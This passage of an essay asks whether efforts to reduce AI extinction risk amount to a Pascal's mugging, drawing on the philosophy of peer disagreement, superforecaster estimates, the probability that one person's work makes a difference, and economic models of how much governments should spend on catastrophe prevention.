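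Alexander then looked for routes to human-level AI that the objectors might not have considered. Suppose there's a 1 percent chance that genetic engineering will produce tens of thousands of people far cleverer than anyone alive, and a 1 percent chance that they could then build human-level AI within the century. This route alone has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the objector's total for all routes. The example is dated, since superforecasters now expect human-level AI before 2100 even without genetic engineering. But the method is a useful test of any very small estimate, because one overlooked route can have a higher probability than the entire estimate.

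The trivia experiments are less useful, since they measure how sure people are of their own answers. People often make the opposite mistake with rare events and give numbers that are too high. An objector who puts AI risk at 1 in a billion may be too sure of the argument behind that number, while a forecaster who writes 0.38 percent may have had a much smaller chance in mind. The experiments are a good reason to distrust very low estimates, but they don't show that the high ones are right.

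Alexander also looked at a survey of about 1,400 readers of LessWrong, a website about rationality. About 80 of them were at least 99.9 percent certain that intelligent aliens exist elsewhere in our galaxy, and about 170 were at least that certain that they don't. So at least 80 people were almost certain of something false. Alexander thinks two rational people who discover such a disagreement shouldn't both stay so sure.

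### Can an objector judge the forecasters fairly?

Philosophers call this problem peer disagreement. An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed as you and about as likely to get the question right. Kelly (2010) argues against the Equal Weight View, which he defines as the view that you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own.

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen describes two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and have equally good records of doing so. One gets $43 and the other $45. Even most philosophers who reject the Equal Weight View agree that each friend should become much less confident.

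Christensen explains this with a principle he calls Independence, which is that you shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind your own view when you decide how seriously to take someone who disagrees with you. The friend who got $43 can't say, "The answer is $43, so she made a mistake and I can ignore her." Lougheed explains in *The Epistemology of Agreement and the Independence Thesis* that philosophers who accept the principle think relying on your own reasoning in this way begs the question against the other person.

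For AI risk, Independence rules out saying that superforecasters must be bad at judging extinction because they gave 0.38 percent and the real figure is 1 in a billion. Defenders likewise can't dismiss Thorstad's estimate as not credible merely because it's so low, and then claim that every credible estimate is above the threshold.

The principle allows people to use facts about how anyone reached their answer. Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, imagines knowing that your friend is bad at sums with sevens in them, and seeing three sevens on the bill. You can take that into account without assuming that your own total is right. Likewise, an objector can point out that superforecasters underestimated AI progress, or that nobody has tested them on events this rare, and a defender can reply that the progress surprised sceptics too.

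Disputes about AI are more complicated than disagreements over a restaurant bill. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants. Even setting aside her reasoning about abortion, Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion. Elga defends the Equal Weight View but concludes that it doesn't require Ann to give Beth's opinion the same weight as her own.

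An objector who disagrees with worried AI researchers about the nature of intelligence, the pace of technology and whether long theoretical arguments are worth anything could say the same about them. That is much harder to say about the sceptics in the 2023 project, who shared much of the objector's outlook and still had a median estimate of 0.12 percent. If the objector gives that figure 5 percent weight and an estimate of zero the rest, the average is about 1 in 17,000.

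Some superforecasters also agree with the objector and gave tiny figures, but their answers make little difference to an average. Half of the superforecasters gave 0.38 percent or more, so the group's average would be at least 0.19 percent even if everyone else had answered zero.

Christensen accepts that people can sometimes be so sure of an answer that other people's opinions hardly matter. Suppose you worked out a bill on paper, checked it several times with a calculator and got $43 every time. You could stay confident when your friend said it was $45, because you know that you are sober and not joking, and you can't be as sure about her. But this depends on using a method so reliable that honest disagreement almost never happens. People who have thought carefully about AI disagree all the time, so an objector can't explain the disagreement by supposing that everyone else isn't serious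 or thinking clearly.

Some philosophers think that Independence is false. *From Independence to Conciliationism* (Lord 2013) describes a postal worker who believes that Adams lives in your flat, because letters for Adams keep arriving there. You live in the flat and know that Adams has moved out. It would be absurd if you couldn't use that knowledge in deciding whether to trust the postal worker. Lord also describes a philosophy professor who disagrees with a student about what argument a passage contains, and who can surely point to the sentence that proves the student wrong.

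These examples help an objector who knows something that the forecasters don't. An objector with a new argument, or with far more technical knowledge than a typical superforecaster, may be in the professor's position, but relying on familiar arguments doesn't put an objector there, because the tournament's participants had months to discuss them. Lord accepts that his two examples don't refute a narrower principle that covers only peers with the same evidence, though he thinks it is probably false too.

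The dispute over Independence is unlikely to end soon. *More Hope for Conciliationism* says that it is still unsettled whether evidence of our own unreliability should change our beliefs about other things, but that if it should, we should probably also move towards a peer's view when we disagree. Christensen joked to the online magazine 3:16 AM that he is probably a bit more confident of his theory than the theory allows, given how many good philosophers reject it.

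An objector might therefore think there is only a 10 percent chance that they should give the superforecasters any weight. If the right weight in that case is 5 percent, and they average over this doubt as well, their estimate is about 1 in 53,000. This is below Buffon's threshold but 19 times Lewis's. Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own paper. They say that even if there is a 90 percent chance that their method is wrong, a report's figure of 1 in a billion should still rise to about 1 in 10 million.

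### The objector's best answer

All of these calculations start by giving the forecasters' estimates some weight, and an objector can ask why they deserve it. Christensen considers a man in a foil hat who thinks that nearly everyone is deluded and that Elvis has told him so. The man disputes so many of our beliefs that we can hardly show we are saner than he is without begging the question. Christensen's solution is that we should change our minds only as far as we have good independent reasons to think the other person is reliable. We have no such reasons for the man in the hat, so we don't have to show that we are saner.

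Superforecasters have excellent records, but on a different kind of question, such as who will win an election. They might give something like 0.4 percent to any frightening possibility that they can't rule out. Nobody would notice an error that small in their election forecasts, but it could account for their entire estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe.

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that superforecasters would give a figure like 0.38 percent if that were roughly right, and a 50 percent chance that they would give it if the danger were negligible. Their answer then multiplies the odds that the danger is real by only 1.6. An objector who started with a 1 in 100,000 chance that the right figure is around 0.38 percent would end with 1.6 in 100,000. Multiplying that by 0.38 percent gives an extinction risk of about 1 in 16 million. So the objector can take the forecasters' average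 into account, follow the rules of probability and still arrive at a risk well below Lewis's threshold.

The other complaints about the forecasters are weaker. Selection is a problem mainly for the tournament's experts, not for its superforecasters. Participants also didn't judge the question independently, since they discussed the same arguments and read the same summaries. Elga says that 99 peers who disagree with you should swamp your own opinion if they judged independently. A hundred people who share their evidence count for closer to one opinion than to a hundred, but even one opinion with a weight of 1 in 3,800 is enough to take the average to Lewis's threshold.

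The objector's case rests mainly on the idea that forecasters give about the same figure to any frightening possibility. There is some evidence against this, since the superforecasters' medians for nuclear weapons and natural causes were much lower than their median for AI. But they may have ranked the dangers correctly and still overestimated all of them.

The objector's starting estimate of 1 in 100,000 also needs a defence. If it rests only on a feeling that AI catastrophe is absurd, it comes from someone who has no more practice than the superforecasters at judging tiny probabilities and usually has a worse record on ordinary ones.

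## Is the chance of catastrophe the right probability to look at?

Even if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is right, working on AI risk could still be a Pascal's mugging, because a high chance of disaster doesn't guarantee that anyone can prevent it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley made this point in April 2026. He thinks a gamble is Pascalian when the act has a tiny chance of making a difference, so people who reply that AI catastrophe is likely are citing the wrong probability.

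### The coin that decides heaven or hell

In Thornley's example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley says he can make it land heads, and will if you give him your wallet. You think there is a 1 in a bajillion chance he is telling the truth, but he reminds you that the coin will decide where 10 bajillion people go. When you say this sounds a lot like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be one, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50 percent.

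Nobody would hand over a wallet because of that reply. The stranger makes a difference only if he is telling the truth and the coin would otherwise have landed tails, so the chance that he makes a difference is half of 1 in a bajillion. The example also works without God. If an asteroid has a 50 percent chance of hitting the Earth, a stranger's offer to deflect it by magic is still a Pascalian mugging, because the chance that he can do it is tiny.

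We can write the difference-making probability as a product:

chance of making a difference = chance that the catastrophe would otherwise happen × chance that the act would then prevent it

The second factor can't be more than 1, so the chance of preventing a catastrophe can't be higher than the chance of catastrophe itself. If the chance of catastrophe is tiny, every attempt at prevention has at most a tiny chance of success. But even if the chance of catastrophe is high, a particular attempt's chance of preventing it may be far lower.

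Many critics were already talking about the second factor, the chance of influencing the outcome. The 10⁻¹⁷ that Matthews complained about in 2015 was the effect of a $1,000 donation, not the chance of doom. A commenter told Thornley that he was attacking a straw man, since everyone the commenter knew who disliked giving to AI safety already thought the chance of influencing the outcome was too low. Thornley answered that this chance was exactly the right thing to focus on.

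Another commenter, on LessWrong, defended the people who cite a high chance of doom. The commenter said they are usually arguing about what society or the US government should do, and both sides assume that a determined government could reduce the risk. Thornley agreed that this assumption is safe enough to leave unstated for governments, but he called it "way too doubtful to leave implicit" for one person deciding on a career.

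He nevertheless thinks individuals have a large enough chance of averting catastrophe not to be Pascalian. He says the outcome is still open and his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so their chances are "way higher than 1 in a bajillion".

That is surely true, but it is a weak test. Suppose an argument has to pass through four people, each with a 1 in 10 chance of convincing the next, and that it removes 1 percent of a 0.38 percent risk if it gets to the end. The chance that it prevents a catastrophe is then about 1 in 260 million. Someone who spent a career starting such conversations would have a much higher chance of preventing one, but Thornley doesn't estimate how much higher.

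### From 0.38 percent to one person's share

A hypothetical research programme removes 1 percent of the risk of AI extinction and employs 1,000 people who contribute equally. Both numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, the programme's chance of preventing extinction is 0.0038 × 0.01, or about 1 in 26,000. Each person's share is a thousandth of that, about 1 in 26 million.

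| Chance of catastrophe | Programme's chance of preventing it | Each person's share |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI experts in the tournament) | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 26 million |
| 0.12% (the sceptics in 2023) | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 83 million |
| 1 in 5 million (Thorstad) | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 500 billion |

If the chance of catastrophe is 0.38 percent, the programme's chance of making a difference is below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 but well above Lewis's 1 in a million. The individual's chance is below Lewis's threshold too, but above Tarsney's 1 in a billion.

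Replacing the superforecasters' estimate with the experts' multiplies every figure by eight. Counting the whole programme instead of one person multiplies it by 1,000. So the disagreement that took up four months of the tournament matters less here than the choice of what to count, which is the slicing problem again. The exception is an estimate like Thorstad's, which is 19,000 times lower than the superforecasters' and makes even the whole programme very unlikely to succeed.

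Dividing the programme's chance equally among its members also doesn't always give the chance that one person makes the difference. If losing any one of its 1,000 members would make the programme fail, each of them has the full 1 in 26,000 chance. If it would do just as well with 999, no single member makes a difference. 1 in 26 million is right when each extra person adds the same small amount, which might be roughly true in a large field where many people work on separate problems.

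### Votes, inspections and other small shares

A 1 in 26 million chance is about the same as a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote in a large national election. Lewis cites a rough estimate that a voter's chance is between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters, depending on how close the election is. With 100 million voters, that is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million.

Voting can be worthwhile at these odds because so many people share the benefit. Suppose a win for the better party would be worth $500 to each of 200 million people. A vote with a 1 in 26 million chance of deciding the election is then worth about $3,800 to the country, but only about two-thousandths of a cent to the voter personally. Dismissing all probabilities below 1 in a million would imply that this voter is the victim of a Pascal's mugging, which few people would accept.

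Individual safety engineers often have only a small share in preventing disaster too. Lewis suggests that buildings may collapse about once in a million years of use, or less often, and one careless inspection rarely causes a collapse. This is deliberate, since a building that depends on one person's vigilance is badly designed. He hopes that protecting humanity from AI will turn out to be similar, with many people each making an unlikely disaster slightly less likely. In that case, a tiny personal share would be a sign that the system was working well.

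A LessWrong commenter used the coin example to explain why an act can be worth doing even if its own chance of saving people is tiny. Suppose there are a bajillion costly acts like paying the stranger, and doing all of them is certain to save all 10 bajillion people. Someone who refuses each act because its chance is tiny will refuse all of them, and everyone will go to hell. The commenter thinks a worry about Pascal's mugging that leads to this result is "just dumb".

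This is a good answer to the factor of 1,000 in the table. People who would welcome the programme can't consistently tell every member to stay home because each member's share is too small.

It doesn't change the other two factors, though. All the votes in an election together are certain to decide it, and the commenter's bajillion acts together are certain to save everyone. The 1,000 researchers together still have only a 1 in 26,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Even if the whole world joined in and removed the risk, there would be a 99.62 percent chance that no catastrophe had been coming. Similarly, paying the original mugger a thousand times doesn't help, because all the payments depend on the same unlikely story.

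The chance of catastrophe therefore matters more for decisions about what a whole society should do. It is the most by which everyone's combined efforts could reduce the risk, and a government can get closer to that limit than a single researcher can. When defenders cite 0.38 percent in an argument about public policy, the number is relevant as long as they also have some reason to think that policy can reduce the risk.

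Commenters on Thornley's post raised other differences between AI safety and these examples. Voters help keep a democracy going even when they don't decide the result, and the size of a majority can affect what a government does. Cancer researchers see real advances every year that show their field is making progress, while people who work on AI safety have much less evidence of progress. Voting and the programme also differ on Chappell's test of robust support, because the estimate for voting comes from a well-understood model of elections, while the programme's 1 percent is just an assumption.

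### Work that might raise the risk

In the coin example, paying the stranger either helps or does nothing. One commenter objected that AI safety isn't like this, because a small chance of averting doom comes with a small chance of causing it. According to the commenter, most people in the field think some of its respected projects increase the risk, but they disagree about which ones. For example, research that makes AI systems more obedient might also make them more profitable, so companies build dangerous ones sooner. Thornley agreed that people should consider both chances.

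Backfiring is a bigger problem when the risk is lower. A programme can prevent a catastrophe only in the 0.38 percent of cases where one would otherwise happen, but it can cause one in the other 99.62 percent. If its chance of causing a catastrophe in those cases is more than about 1 in 26,000, it does more harm than good. The limit is about 1 in 3,200 at the experts' 3 percent and 1 in 500 million at Thorstad's figure. It's hard to see how anyone could be sure that a large research programme's chance of backfiring is below 1 in 500 million.

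So a sceptic can accept that the chance of catastrophe is low but not Pascalian, and argue instead that nobody can rule out a similar chance that trying to prevent it would backfire.

We may not know whether the work helps or harms overall. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the programme lowers the risk by 1 in 26,000 and a 40 percent chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. On average, it lowers the risk by a fifth of that, or 1 in 130,000. If the chances are 51 and 49 percent, the average reduction is 1 in 1.3 million, and one new argument could lead us to expect an increase instead.

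If the two chances are exactly equal, the programme is worthless however likely catastrophe is. Hiller and Hasan deal with the mugger this way. But people who study AI for years should usually be able to choose between projects a little better than a coin toss would, and if they can't, they can still try to find out which projects help.

Thorstad raises a similar doubt in an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast Into AI Safety. He says that listeners who are unsure whether a contribution to AI safety will "help or hurt" have much less reason to doubt that they can improve the lives of the poor and the sick.

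### What does a saved life cost?

A commenter asked Thornley how large the chance of success should be before someone devotes a career to AI safety, instead of taking only easy precautions such as wearing a seatbelt. The answer depends on how much the person would give up, so it can't be determined by a threshold for Pascalian probabilities.

Suppose that the programme costs $1 billion and still removes 1 percent of the risk, and that we count only the 8.2 billion people alive today. If the risk is 0.38 percent, the programme saves 0.000038 × 8.2 billion lives in expectation, or about 312,000, at about $3,200 each.

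| Chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI experts) | 2.5 million | $410 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 312,000 | $3,200 |
| 0.12% (the sceptics in 2023) | 98,000 | $10,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon's threshold) | 8,200 | $122,000 |
| 1 in a million (Lewis's threshold) | 82 | $12 million |
| 1 in 5 million (Thorstad) | 16 | $61 million |

Thorstad's estimate is for humanity losing all its power, which might not kill everyone, so treating it as the chance of extinction favours the programme.

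Governments regularly decide how much to spend to prevent deaths. The US Department of Transportation used a "value of a statistical life" of $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. The idea is that if 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death.

By that standard, the programme is excellent value at the superforecasters' estimate and poor value at Thorstad's. At Lewis's threshold it roughly breaks even, but that is a coincidence of the assumed inputs. A programme that cost ten times as much for the same effect would fail the test at a risk that Lewis does not consider Pascalian.

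Charitable donors have a stricter standard, because they can save lives much more cheaply than governments usually do. Thorstad complains on Into AI Safety that effective altruists have moved money away from "saving lives for $5,000 a life right now" and towards salaries in Silicon Valley and Oxford. The programme would save a life for slightly less than $5,000 if the risk is 0.38 percent, but for twice that amount if it is the sceptics' 0.12 percent. Neither risk is close to Pascalian, yet a donor who cares only about people alive today might fund the programme at the higher risk and refuse at the lower one.

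The $3,200 per life is also too low if the disaster is far off. Superforecasters expected most of the risk to come after 2050, by which time many of today's 8.2 billion people will have died of other causes. Government economists also give less weight to future benefits than to present ones. If the lives are saved fifty years from now, discounting them by 3 percent a year raises the cost to about $14,000 each, and discounting by 7 percent raises it to about $95,000. Either figure would still be cheap for a government but not for the donor.

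On the other hand, counting only extinction leaves out disasters that kill many people but not everyone. One sceptical blogger, when pressed for numbers, gave a 1 in 500,000 chance that AI causes extinction but a 1 in 1,000 chance that it kills about a billion people. If the programme reduced both risks by 1 percent, it would save about 10,000 lives in expectation, nearly all of them from the smaller disaster, at around $100,000 each. If we counted only extinction, the cost per life would be about $6 million. For someone with these views, the probability of extinction hardly affects whether the work is worth funding.

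### A government's calculation

Shulman and Thornley do this kind of calculation for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They expect a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They claim these measures would lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

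To make this claim plausible, they ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours that differ only in the things we are uncertain about. They think the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. That is a difference-making probability, and it is above every proposed threshold.

Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so the measures would cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that would save 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7 percent a year for ten years and get $646 billion, well over the cost. They think the measures would more realistically reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points,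 which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

This calculation doesn't depend on 10⁵² future lives. Shulman and Thornley warn governments against relying on the value of future generations, because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would never accept such sacrifices. They estimate that about 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive.

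The weak point is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which they defend as a low bar but don't derive. That figure also covers three dangers. Most of the money would go to protection against pandemics. They put the AI share at up to $10 billion but don't say how much of the benefit would come from the AI spending.

We can work out how effective the AI share would need to be. At the same cautious prices, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. Superforecasters expected an average extinction risk of about 1 in 67,000 a year between 2031 and 2050. The money would therefore have to remove about a tenth of the extinction risk in a decade at that rate. That seems possible, but much less obvious than the case for the whole set of measures. (It ignores benefits that last beyond the decade and disasters that kill 5 billion people without causing extinction,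 both of which would make the AI share easier to justify.)

### Jones's estimate, and when the answer is zero

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from a similar value of life. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the risk is 10 or 20 years away, that could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income every year until then. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent.

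These figures are for removing the whole risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also estimates that society would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year for complete safety, even if the chance of doom were only 1 percent. The paper attributes that 1 percent to LeCun and places it at the bottom of the range among AI experts. But TechRadar put LeCun's estimate below 0.01 percent, less than a hundredth of that figure, and Thorstad's is far lower.

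Real spending would remove only part of the risk, so Jones built a model that allows for this. In his main case, there is a single 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. No amount of money can remove more than half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. He gives no weight to future generations. The best level of spending depends on the risk as follows:

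| Risk of extinction over the decade | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0 |

The risk in the last row, 0.1 percent, is well above both Buffon's threshold and Lewis's, so calling it Pascalian would be unreasonable. Yet in this model it is right to spend nothing on it, because the money would do more good elsewhere.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was too low or too hard to reduce. In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), he said he didn't know the right figure but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He suggested at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

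However, the March 2025 version of the model seems to contain a mistake. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk in his main case is worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years costs 158 percent of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, so the country would be paying about four times what the protection is worth.

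Jones's model appears to count the benefits of ten years of spending against the cost of one. As he wrote the equation, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk over the decade is above about 0.24 percent. If we include the cost of all ten years, that threshold rises to about 2.4 percent, and the best level of spending in his main case is zero. His rough calculation with the $100,000 doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't establish how much safety the money can buy.

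Even without the correction, superforecasters' estimates wouldn't justify any spending in this model. Their 0.38 percent estimate covers the whole period to 2100, and their median estimate for extinction by 2050 was about 0.03 percent. Someone could reply that research done now will also protect people after 2050, a benefit the model doesn't count.

The effectiveness of the spending is a bigger question. In Jones's main case, spending a year of US GDP (about $31 trillion) removes a quarter of the total risk. The imaginary programme earlier in this section removes 1 percent of the risk for $1 billion, which makes each dollar roughly a thousand times as effective. If Jones is right about effectiveness, the programme's cost per expected life saved, at a 0.38 percent risk, is about $3 million instead of $3,200.

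If a government counted everyone in the world equally, that cost per life would still be below the official value of a statistical life. But if the US government counted only Americans, about 4 percent of the world's population, the cost would be more than $70 million per life. The first billion dollars could easily do more good than Jones's model implies, because a small field can start with its most promising research. However, nobody has measured how much any amount of money reduces the risk.
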